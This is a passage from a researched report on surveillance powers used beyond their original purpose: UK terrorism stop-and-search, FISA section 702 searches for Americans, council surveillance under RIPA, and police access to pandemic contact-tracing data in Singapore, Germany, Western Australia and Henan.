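British police can normally search someone in the street only if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 suspended that rule in designated areas. A senior officer could designate an area for up to 28 days if he or she considered it "expedient" for preventing terrorism, and a government minister had to confirm the designation. Any constable there could stop and search anyone for articles connected with terrorism.

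Parliament meant this stop and search power as a short-term measure for exceptional cases, according to *Stop and search under the Terrorism Act 2000* by the law-reform charity JUSTICE, which gives the example of a bomb threat against St Paul's Cathedral. Instead, the police designated all of Greater London for its use as soon as the power came into force in 2001. They kept the designation in place for years by renewing it every 28 days, which complied with the time limit. Officers could make these designations in secret (New Law Journal's *Stop & search halted* (2010)).

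In September 2003 police used section 44 to search Kevin Gillan, who was on his way to protest at an arms fair in east London, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist covering the protest. The two argued that Parliament had intended the power only for an imminent threat to a specific place. Britain's highest court ruled against them in 2006 because the text contained no such limit. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* that the power violated the right to respect for private life because its wording gave the police too much discretion.

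The judges were struck by the search statistics, which Privacy International's *European Court rules against UK anti-terrorism stop and search powers* reproduces. Police carried out 33,177 section 44 searches in 2004/5 and 117,278 in 2007/8. Lord Carlile, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, reported that some searches had led to arrests for other crimes, but none had ever related to a terrorism offence. Random searches might deter an attacker without ever catching one, so this record does not by itself prove that officers were using section 44 for ordinary policing. The arms-fair searches are stronger evidence, because they show how readily police used the power on people at a protest.

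The government tried to appeal and failed, and in July 2010 it suspended the use of section 44 to search people without suspicion. Parliament repealed the section in 2012 and replaced it with a tighter power, section 47A. To designate an area for searches, a senior officer must now reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and consider the designation necessary to prevent it. The designation can cover no more area or time than necessary, and can last at most 14 days. Police in Great Britain did not use the new power until September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a London Underground train at Parsons Green. Police in Northern Ireland have also had the power but did not use it in 2024, according to the Northern Ireland Office's *Northern Ireland Terrorism Legislation* statistics.

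## How did foreign-intelligence data come to be searched for Americans?

The 2013 leaks that exposed the bulk collection of phone records also exposed a programme that collects the content of messages. The programme operates under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 to let intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. Section 702 forbids the agencies from targeting Americans, but the FBI searched the collected data for information about Americans as many as 3.4 million times in 2021.

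### From a foreign target to an American's messages

The process starts each year when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications to the surveillance court. These describe the kinds of foreign intelligence they want and come with rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the data. The judges review the categories and rules but do not approve individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Director's office.

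Analysts at the NSA and the FBI choose the targets. Each must be a foreigner who is reasonably believed to be abroad and likely to have, receive or pass on foreign intelligence of an approved kind. The analyst need not suspect the target of a crime. The government then gives the target's email addresses or phone numbers to American phone and internet companies, which must hand over the communications. Companies that refuse can be fined $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

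When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies receive both sides of the exchange. Gathering a non-target's communications in this way is called incidental collection. Agencies generally keep unreviewed messages for up to five years. The government publishes the number of targets but not the number of Americans whose messages it holds.

In the last step, an FBI agent queries the data by entering an American's name, phone number or email address, and the system returns any matching material the FBI already has. No judge approves the search. The FBI can search only its own part of the collection, which covers targets relevant to its full national-security investigations. These made up about 3% of all targets in 2025, or roughly 10,600.

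The purpose of surveillance under Section 702 can change when an agency searches the messages it has collected. The law bans "reverse targeting", which means monitoring a foreigner in order to read a particular American's messages, so an agency cannot collect messages to investigate an American. But once it has collected a foreign target's messages, it can search them for an American.

The government disputes that this is a change of purpose. ODNI calls a query "a basic analytic step" and points out that it collects no new data. A search may identify an American company that foreign hackers are attacking, or show that a traveller merely shares a terrorist's name. Critics reply that the government normally needs a warrant to read an American's messages, but under section 702 it needs no warrant either to collect them or to search for them.

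### Who allowed the searches

The 2008 law did not mention queries. Agencies set the rules for them in internal procedures, which the surveillance court reviewed in secret. The NSA's first procedures barred searches for Americans. In October 2011 the court approved new procedures that allowed such searches in most of the NSA's section 702 data, and the public learned of the decision almost two years later.

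The FBI had more freedom from the start because it is both a police force and an intelligence agency. It could search the data for foreign intelligence or solely for evidence of an ordinary crime, and the court upheld this practice in 2015. Congress first legislated on these searches in January 2018, when it required each agency to have written procedures for them and required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in criminal investigations.

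As with the Danish police and DNA from burglary scenes, the rules allowed the searches, but the public case for section 702 was about foreigners abroad. The people who could have objected did not know the rules had changed.

### How many searches the FBI ran

The FBI's counts run from December to November, although officials often label them as calendar years. The counting method changed once, with the report for 2022.

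| Twelve months to November | Searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Searches, including duplicates |
| 2021, recounted | Just under 3 million | Different search terms |
| 2022 | 119,383 (about 204,000 by the old method) | Different search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms |

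The figures for 2021 and the old-method figure for 2022 come from ODNI's earlier transparency reports. The other 2022 figure comes from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, and the last three figures come from ODNI's latest report.

The new method removes duplicates, so if ten agents search for the same email address, the FBI now counts one search term. The change in method explains little of the drop after 2021, because the total fell by about 94% under the old method and 96% under the new one. A single investigation explains more of the drop, because in 2021 the FBI ran about 1.9 million searches for possible victims of foreign hackers who were trying to break into critical infrastructure. Without those searches, the 2021 total would still have been around 1.5 million under the old method.

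None of these figures is a count of people, since one person may account for ten search terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. "Americans" here also includes permanent residents and many US companies. The FBI can overcount when it runs many searches together as a "batch job". If one of 50 terms in a batch relates to an American, the FBI reports all 50 as searches for Americans.

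The latest increase was 34%, from 5,518 to 7,413. The FBI gave the new total in a letter to Congress but did not explain the rise, and a spokesperson declined to comment to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The FBI estimated that 3,934 of the 2025 search terms concerned subjects or targets of its investigations and that it had used 786 mainly to protect the person named. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center also search for Americans. Together they reported 7,724 terms in 2025 for searches that could return the content of messages, about twice as many as in 2023.

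### What the figure of 278,000 counts

The 278,000 FBI searches often cited in articles about section 702 are searches that broke the FBI's rules, usually because the agent had no good reason to expect that they would find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion blog, correctly describes the figure as the number of improper searches in a surveillance-court opinion written in April 2022 and released in 2023. Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, gives it as the number of searches for Americans in a single year, but the total number of searches was far higher than 278,000 in 2021 and lower in 2022.

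The figure is hard to turn into an error rate. Justice Department reviewers checked samples of searches at FBI field offices, so they probably missed some violations. One badly designed batch job could also add thousands of violations at once.

In one such case, an analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were tied closely enough to foreign influence to meet the standard. FBI staff also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The searches included people on both sides of American politics, which helps explain why opposition to them is bipartisan.

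These cases broke existing rules, and the government says that few such breaches now occur. *Section 702 By the Numbers* reports that 98.9% of the FBI's reviewed searches for Americans now follow the rules. If that rate applied to all 7,413 search terms, about 80 would have been used in violation of the rules.

### What Congress changed in 2024

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, and in April 2024 Congress extended it for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The Act put into law several restrictions that the FBI had already adopted. Before each search for an American, an agent must now write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or FBI lawyer. The FBI's systems must leave section 702 data out of a search unless the agent chooses to include it, and the Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days.

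The Act also stopped the FBI from searching solely for evidence of a crime, except to deal with a threat to life or to meet a duty to preserve or disclose evidence in a court case. The FBI ran 1,081 searches under the disclosure exception in the year to November 2025, up from 113 a year earlier. Some of these searches may help defendants, because prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defence.

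Congress did not require a warrant to search the data for Americans. A House amendment to require one failed on a 212–212 tie. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, had recommended in 2023 that such searches require the surveillance court's approval.

The searches fell by 90% in the year the Act took effect, but most of the total decline came earlier, after the FBI changed its own systems and rules. The effect of those changes is hard to separate from that of outside pressure, because the FBI made them while the court was criticising it and Congress was preparing to decide on renewal.

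The same Act tightened the rules on searches but widened collection. It added the international trade in drugs such as fentanyl to the definition of foreign intelligence. The court refused the first drug certification in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans, then approved an amended version that April. The Act also allowed the government to compel help from any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. This wording is so broad that the Act had to make exceptions for hotels, homes and restaurants.

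Collection under section 702 has also widened, through a public vote and a list of foreign targets that grew by 30% between 2023 and 2025. The wider definition covers drug trafficking abroad, and there is little sign so far that the programme has become a tool for ordinary policing at home, as secret searches under section 213 did. ODNI reports no case from 2023 to 2025 in which section 702 data led the FBI's criminal division to open an investigation of an American who posed no national-security threat. This count would miss cases where the data helped an investigation that was already open.

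### The Hasbajrami ruling

A federal court in Brooklyn rejected the government's argument that it needs no warrant to search messages it has collected lawfully. The case involved Agron Hasbajrami, an Albanian citizen and permanent US resident. FBI agents arrested him at a New York airport in 2011 as he was on his way to join a militant group in Pakistan. The government told him only after he had pleaded guilty to terrorism charges that some of its evidence was collected under section 702.

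In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the collection of Hasbajrami's messages with foreign targets. But it held that searching the stored data for an American had to be judged separately under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It sent the case back to the lower court to find out what the FBI had searched for. In a decision made public in January 2025, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for Hasbajrami's communications had violated the amendment.

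Hasbajrami gained little from the ruling, because the judge let the evidence stand on the ground that the agents had relied in good faith on the law as they understood it. Other courts do not have to follow her decision, and it concerned searches made more than a decade earlier under looser rules. The decision is important for its reasoning, because if a search is a separate intrusion, permission to collect data for one purpose does not settle whether the government may search it for another.

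### Searches that nobody logged

The surveillance court issued another opinion on section 702 on 17 March 2026, and it was still secret that autumn. Press reports say that the judges criticised the government for using filter tools to find Americans' messages without recording the activity as queries. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary critical of the government, an analyst using these tools runs a broad search and then narrows the results to messages involving a particular person, who may be an American.

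Narrowing the results in this way can bring up the same messages as a direct search for the American's name. If the system does not treat it as a query, the analyst does not have to give a reason or get approval, and auditors do not check it. It is also left out of the yearly total, so the reported figures may be too low. Nobody outside the government knows by how much, or how many of these searches would have met the rules. The 98.9% compliance rate has the same weakness, because it covers only searches that someone recorded or reviewers identified.

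The 2024 Act gave the government 180 days to review important surveillance-court opinions for release. Macon puts the deadline for this opinion at 13 September 2026. The government missed the deadline, so the public could not read the court's criticism while Congress was debating whether the existing safeguards were adequate.

### Why collection continued after the law lapsed

Congress extended section 702 for short periods in the spring of 2026 but could not agree on a longer renewal. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension with more oversight of FBI searches and no warrant requirement. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The 52 included seven Republicans, whom Knox (2026) names in *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan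 plan blows up*.

The immediate obstacle to renewal was President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who normally supported section 702 feared that Pulte would misuse the data, and refused to renew it while he remained the choice. This obstacle had little to do with FBI searches. The House then rejected even a three-week extension by 198 votes to 218. Locke Step says that 19 Republicans voted no because the bill lacked a warrant requirement. Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June.

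Collection continued because, under the law, a certification lasts its full year even if the statute expires first. The court had approved the latest certifications in March, and companies must still comply with orders under them. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

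Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence after the dispute over Pulte, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies began to refuse orders. So for roughly the first nine months, the sunset clause has put pressure on Congress without cutting off the agencies' access to data.

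### The dispute over renewal

Supporters of section 702 have strong evidence that the collection is useful. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. But that figure measures the value of collecting foreigners' communications, which few members of Congress want to stop, not how much would be lost if the FBI needed a warrant to search the data for an American. Warrants could slow urgent cases, and an agent checking an early lead may not have enough evidence to get one. Supporters of a warrant requirement say the law could make exceptions for emergencies.

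The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections made the timing of renewal more important. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew the law in the closing session of the old Congress because he expected the next one to pass "a very different 702". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed adding the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that some Democratic supporters of the programme thought their own party's victory hurt the chances of renewal.

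Civil-liberties groups opposed the plan because members would have to vote on the whole defence bill, with no separate vote on a warrant. Senator Dick Durbin, the top Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, doubted that Congress could finish a renewal that year. By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include section 702. On 3 December, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had taken a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a temporary government-funding measure. Negotiators had not yet released the text.

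## Why did British councils use covert surveillance against minor offences?

British councils used covert surveillance against minor offences because enforcing the law on such offences is part of their job. Parliament gave surveillance powers to local councils, which collect rubbish, inspect shops and run school admissions, as well as to agencies that investigate serious crime. Until 2012, the law set no minimum level of seriousness for the crimes councils could investigate this way, and councils approved their own operations.

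### What the law allowed

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) regulated three techniques that councils came to use. Directed surveillance means secretly watching someone for a particular investigation in a way likely to reveal private information, for example by following their car. A covert human intelligence source is an informant or undercover officer who builds a relationship with someone to obtain information secretly. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, who oversaw the power to obtain communications data, described this data as the "who", "when" and "where" of a communication. It does not include what was said.

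Councils could use directed surveillance and informants from the start. An order that took effect in January 2004 also gave them access to communications data. Protests had forced the Home Secretary, David Blunkett, to withdraw an earlier version in 2002.

A second order, which took effect on 5 January 2004, allowed more public bodies to use directed surveillance and informants, according to the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* for 2003–04. But it also narrowed the grounds on which councils in England and Wales could use them. The original Act had let councils cite purposes such as national security, public health or tax collection, but the order limited them to preventing or detecting crime, or preventing disorder.

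Before the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 changed the system, councils could use covert surveillance without outside approval. *Part 2* of the official notes to the Act explains that a service manager or someone of similar rank could approve an operation.

Unlike most surveillance laws, RIPA also does not make covert surveillance automatically unlawful when it is done without an authorisation. An authorisation protects the council by making the surveillance "lawful for all purposes" if officers keep to its terms. A cautious council therefore had a reason to fill in a RIPA form for work it might once have done without one, and some of the surveillance that looked new may have been existing work that councils had started to authorise formally.

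### Was RIPA an anti-terrorism law?

The press often described councils' use of covert surveillance as function creep. Solicitors Journal's *Council slammed over use of surveillance powers* says that RIPA gave councils extended powers "to use surveillance to fight terrorism" and that councils then used them to investigate litter and school admissions. On that account, RIPA, like the section 44 stop and search power, was meant for counter-terrorism and came to be used for other purposes.

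The description is misleading. In 2000 the government mainly argued that public bodies already used these techniques and needed a clear legal basis for them before the Human Rights Act took effect that October. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act listed crime as a ground for surveillance from the start, and after January 2004 English and Welsh councils could not use directed surveillance on national-security grounds.

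Even so, the debate in 2000 was mostly about the police, the intelligence agencies and the internet. Few voters could have guessed that a council would use the Act to check a family's address. Most council surveillance was therefore lawful but unexpected, like the Danish police's use of DNA from burglary scenes.

Sir Christopher Rose, the Chief Surveillance Commissioner, inspected how public bodies used these powers. In the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2009), he said their use was generally "proper and of a good standard", but he was concerned that some councils were still authorising surveillance on grounds they had not been allowed to use since 2004. He also objected to ministers urging public bodies not to use their powers where the law plainly allowed it. If the government wanted councils to stop, he wrote, Parliament should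 take the powers away.

### The family in Poole

In early 2008 two people phoned Poole Borough Council to say that Jenny Paton had given a false address to get her child into an oversubscribed school. Paton and her partner owned one property inside the school's catchment area and one outside it. To qualify, the child had to be living inside the area on 11 January 2008.

On 8 February the council's head of children's services asked for surveillance of the couple and their three children, aged between 3 and 10. The head of legal services approved it the same day. The form listed both crime and national security as grounds, perhaps because nobody had deleted the standard wording.

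For three weeks an education officer drove past both properties every day. Once he followed Paton and her children along ten roads to a school. He saw the car at the catchment address only once and concluded that the family lived at the other property. But Paton ran a mail-order business from that property and visited it daily. The council decided that, on balance, the family had been living in the catchment area on the relevant date, and gave the child a place.

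Paton complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears cases about covert surveillance. In *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010), the tribunal ruled that the surveillance was unlawful and had breached the whole family's right to respect for private life. The council had not shown that it was trying to prevent or detect a crime. It named no offence on its form, and its aim was to find out where the family lived and refuse the school place if necessary. Nobody had considered whether it was necessary to watch the children, whom no one suspected of anything. The surveillance was also badly suited to its purpose, since it began a month after the date that mattered.

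The Independent's *Council defends 'minimal' spying* reported that Poole council's barrister argued the council had invaded the family's privacy only "minimally", and that the council had used RIPA in two other catchment cases. The council had a legitimate problem, because a parent who lies about an address can take a school place from a child who is entitled to it. But the judges pointed out that the council had not first tried interviewing the parents or visiting either property.

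The ruling did not ban surveillance over school places. The judges said that different facts, new legal arguments or a new criminal offence might lead to a different result. UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that other councils might still spy on families for similar reasons. Poole apologised and said it would stop using RIPA in admissions cases (Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case*). Its cabinet had adopted that policy before the ruling, after a council committee recommended it.

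Poole's surveillance of the Patons breached RIPA, so it is a poor guide to council surveillance in general, most of which probably complied with the Act. It does show that internal approval was a weak safeguard. The council's own head of legal services approved the operation after taking advice from a colleague who specialised in education law.

### How much surveillance councils carried out

No official series counts council surveillance from 2000 to the present. For years the Office of Surveillance Commissioners published a single total for all public bodies outside law enforcement, including councils and government departments. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which replaced it in 2017, counts councils separately.

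| Period | Directed surveillance authorisations | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 9,535 | All bodies outside law enforcement |
| 2008–09 | 9,894 | The same; government departments made up over half |
| 2012–13 | 5,827 | The same; the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made up 3,902 |
| 2013–14 | 4,412 | The same; the DWP made up 73% |
| 2018 | 309 | Councils only |
| 2020 | 156 | Councils only |
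| 2024 | 206 | Councils only |

The change in who is counted explains much of the apparent collapse between 2014 and 2018. The earlier totals still set an upper limit for councils, which made at most about 4,900 authorisations in 2008–09, when the controversy was near its height. One authorisation may cover several people, as it did in Poole.

The figures also depend on what public bodies chose to report. According to the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' report for 2012–13, only 86.7% of public bodies outside law enforcement replied, and nearly half of those that did had authorised no covert activity.

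Councils also varied in their use of communications data. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2015) listed 95 councils that had used the power in 2014, 160 that had used it only in earlier years and 172 that had never used it.

The kinds of offence that councils used surveillance against are harder to establish. Rose thought a detailed breakdown of the figures would be misleading. His yearly tables of offences covered only bugging and similar methods, which councils could not authorise. Inspection reports and press coverage mention benefit fraud, trading-standards cases, anti-social behaviour, litter and school admissions, but they don't show how common each was, so the litter cases that made headlines may have been a small part of the total.

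### The case for council surveillance

Benefit fraud takes money from public funds, fly-tipping (dumping waste illegally) can poison land, and rogue traders often pick elderly victims. These offences are also hard to prove through open investigation. A fly-tipper can leave before a warden arrives, and a trader who recognises an inspector can behave well until the inspector leaves.

Rose accepted much of this argument. He noted in 2009 that councils have a duty to deal with relatively minor offences that matter a lot to local people, and need evidence to do so. Where covert surveillance was likely to be invasive, he saw a strong case for an authorisation, because it left a record that someone could check.

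A council that stops using covert surveillance does not necessarily watch fewer people. Rose suggested in 2013 that councils might turn to permanently recording cameras, which could cost more. Such cameras are less secretive than an officer in a parked car, but they record everyone who passes.

These arguments are strongest for fraud and organised dumping. They are weaker for litter, where the harm is small, and for school places, where a council can ask for more documents or visit the home.

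### The 2012 reforms

The coalition government that took office in 2010 promised to curb council surveillance. Britain's data-protection regulator had similar concerns. Its *Information Commissioner's report to Parliament on the state of surveillance* (2010) said public bodies had in several cases used powers granted for pressing problems against lesser ones.

From 1 November 2012, the Protection of Freedoms Act required councils in England and Wales to get a magistrate's approval before using directed surveillance, informants or communications data. A separate order that took effect the same day limited councils' use of directed surveillance to offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison. It made exceptions for selling alcohol or tobacco to children, which councils often investigate by sending a young volunteer to try to buy some. The six-month threshold did not apply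 to informants.

The threshold ruled out surveillance for littering, which is punished by a fine, but still allowed it for benefit fraud and fly-tipping. It would not necessarily have protected the Patons, because the offence Poole relied on was fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. A council that could plausibly allege fraud over a school place would still meet the threshold, and the magistrate would then decide whether to allow the surveillance.

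Magistrates rejected 26 of 517 council applications (5%) in 2013–14, according to the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2014). Councils may have dropped weak applications before they reached court, so the low rejection rate does not prove that magistrates approved applications without scrutiny. But the inspectors found that magistrates' knowledge of the law varied widely. One approved surveillance that had already taken place, and another signed a form containing the details of a different case.

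### How much of the fall was due to the law?

Most of the recorded fall in authorisations came too early for the reforms to have caused it directly. Authorisations by bodies outside law enforcement fell by about 5,500 between 2008–09 and 2013–14. About three-quarters of that fall had happened by March 2013, five months after the new rules took effect. Councils may have cut back in anticipation, since the government had announced its plans by 2011, but they also had other reasons to do so.

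Councils' recorded use of covert surveillance fell partly because of money. They often told inspectors that they could no longer justify the staff time and equipment. Benefit-fraud work was also moving to the Department for Work and Pensions, which authorised surveillance that council officers often helped to carry out. Those operations continued but no longer appeared in the councils' figures. Bad publicity probably mattered as well. Poole, for example, backed down before any court or statute required it to change its policy.

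The 2012 reforms did not apply to the police, but police authorisations for directed surveillance still fell by 40% between 2008–09 and 2013–14, compared with 55% for bodies outside law enforcement. Rose suspected that the police figure fell partly because officers had learned to amend an existing authorisation instead of applying for a new one. Changes in paperwork may also explain some of the decline elsewhere.

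Some evidence suggests that the law itself reduced the use of covert surveillance. The DWP did not need a magistrate's approval, and its authorisations fell by about 17% between 2012–13 and 2013–14. Authorisations by the remaining bodies, including councils, fell by about 38%, even though more bodies sent in figures. One borough council made 47 authorisations between 2010 and the start of the new rules, then none in the next 16 months. The transfer of benefit-fraud cases could explain part of the difference between the two declines, and Rose said only that the decline "may, or may not" have resulted from the need for a magistrate's approval.

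Most likely, publicity and budget cuts had already reduced council surveillance a great deal, and the reforms reduced it further. The decline continued for years under the same basic rules. Morris reports in *Public authorities and surveillance* that public authorities' use of surveillance fell substantially in 2015–16. Council authorisations halved in 2020, when the pandemic began, and have only partly recovered.

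The official yearly totals exclude surveillance conducted outside RIPA, so they cannot show how much of it now takes place. A council may still watch someone covertly over an offence below the six-month threshold, but it then loses the Act's legal protection and must justify the surveillance under human-rights law. Rose advised councils that did this to keep the same records as they would under RIPA, so that inspectors could check them later.

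By contrast, councils' use of communications data has risen. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 212 council authorisations in 2020 and 418 in 2024, twice the number for directed surveillance that year. These requests now go to IPCO staff instead of a magistrate. The report does not explain the increase, which could reflect fraud moving online, easier approval or both. Councils still accounted for only about one in 800 communications-data authorisations in 2024.

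## Was pandemic data kept for public health?

The covid pandemic allows a closer comparison than the earlier cases because governments introduced many monitoring systems for the same purpose within about two years. Most were for contact tracing, which means finding people who have been near an infected person so they can isolate or get tested. Police in Singapore, Germany and Western Australia obtained data from these systems for criminal investigations, and officials in the Chinese province of Henan used a health-monitoring system against protesters. The systems differed in their technical design and in the laws that protected their data.

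### Singapore's promise

Singapore launched a phone app called TraceTogether in March 2020 and later added a small wearable token. Devices near each other exchanged temporary identifiers over Bluetooth and stored the ones they received. *BlueTrace* (Bay, Kek and colleagues, 2020) explains that the health authority made each identifier by encrypting a user's ID number, and only the authority had the key to decrypt it. Users who tested positive uploaded their stored identifiers, and the authority decrypted them and phoned those users' contacts.

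In June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the system, told Parliament that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*, 2020). On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a junior home-affairs minister, told an MP that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The Criminal Procedure Code gave them this power by letting them order anyone to produce data.

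The next day, Balakrishnan said in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data (Speech by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (2021) that he had not thought of the code when he gave his earlier assurance. Malay Mail (2021) reported that he also said the police had used the data once, in a murder investigation. On 8 January, the government acknowledged its "error" in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (MDDI, 2021), a statement on the digital ministry's website, but argued that the police should not lose access completely.

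The law had allowed this use from the start, but the public had not known. If Balakrishnan's account is right, the minister in charge had overlooked it. A general power to demand evidence applied to the new data automatically, so nobody needed to decide to widen TraceTogether. Keeping the promise would have required an explicit exemption from that power.

In February 2021 Parliament passed an urgent law that limited police use to seven categories of serious offence. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) lists them:

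- offences involving weapons, explosives or corrosive substances
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault

The limits overrode all other laws, and officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law also covered SafeEntry, the national system for checking in at buildings.

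Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) described the law as allowing police access, which is accurate relative to what Balakrishnan had promised. But the law already in force covered any criminal investigation, so the new law restricted police access. Opposition MP Sylvia Lim, in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), argued that the government could have avoided the row by being clear from the beginning.

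Participation did not obviously collapse after the disclosure. Balakrishnan put it at 78% on 5 January, and by 1 February more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token. But these figures would not show whether people had stopped carrying the token or switched the app off.

Singapore also closed the system, as it had said it would. The Ministry of Health (2023) announced in February 2023 that it had deleted the identifiable data on its servers. The government kept registration details in case it needed to restart the system, then deleted them by February 2024, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The one exception was data from a murder case in May 2020, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

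### Germany's ban and the Mainz case

German restaurants initially collected their guests' contact details on paper. In Science Media Center's *Luca-App*, an expert recalled that Bavarian police had used these lists for unrelated investigations in the summer of 2020. That November, a federal law restricted the use of such records to contact tracing.

Luca, a privately developed app that several German states bought, replaced paper records. Guests scanned a code when they arrived at a venue, and the system stored an encrypted record of their visit. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) explains that the health office and the venue both had to agree before anyone could decrypt the guests' details. The developer said it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them.

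On 29 November 2021 a man was fatally injured in a fall as he left a restaurant in Mainz. Police and prosecutors looking for witnesses asked the local health office for the restaurant's Luca data. The office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to release the data (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). Police then contacted 21 guests. The requirement that two parties agree to a release was meant to stop either one from misusing the data alone, so it gave little protection once the health office was helping the police.

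The state's data-protection commissioner opened an investigation and said the law plainly banned this use. LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022) reports that the authorities involved had by then conceded that they should not have used the data. IAPP's *Police use COVID-19 tracking data to identify witnesses* (2022) reports that prosecutors apologised to the people contacted.

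Two months later the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz reviewed the Mainz case and came to the opposite conclusion, that the access was lawful, according to the state's justice ministry (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022). The minister would explain the reasons only in a closed session, so outsiders cannot check how the office reconciled its finding with the ban.

The office's reasoning in some other cases is public. Police in the state had also used paper guest lists in two investigations of attempted manslaughter and one of theft by a gang. The office considered all three offences serious enough to outweigh the guests' interest in privacy. It rejected the use of a guest's contact slip to identify a man accused of sexually insulting a waitress. Local prosecutors had already dropped that case.

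Germany's ban was stricter on paper than Singapore's law because it made no exception for serious crime. The Koblenz office nevertheless read an exception into it broad enough to cover gang theft, which is not on Singapore's list. It is uncertain whether German courts would have accepted that reading, but the ban's wording alone did not prevent the office from adopting it.

### Western Australia's loophole

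Western Australia's SafeWA app also recorded venue visits, and the government had assured the public that only contact tracers would use the data. In 2021 the public learned that police had obtained the data twice. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* says police were investigating two serious crimes, while The Conversation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust* links both requests to one murder investigation.

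The police had acted lawfully. The government asked them to stop, but the police commissioner refused, and in June ministers introduced a bill to limit the data "definitively" to contact tracing (iTnews' *WA moves to plug legislative gaps after cops access check-in app data*). The law took effect that month. Unlike Singapore, Western Australia enforced its original promise instead of adding exceptions.

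The government had known about the police access since April and did not tell the public until mid-June. People who checked in during those two months relied on an assurance that ministers knew was false.

### Henan's red codes

China's health codes affected people's lives more directly. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could keep them off public transport and out of most buildings, or lead to quarantine.

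In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan froze customers' deposits. Depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, but in June many found that their health codes had turned red although they had no known exposure to covid. The city's Communist Party disciplinary commission later reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Only 446 had come to Zhengzhou, and the other 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone had sent them.

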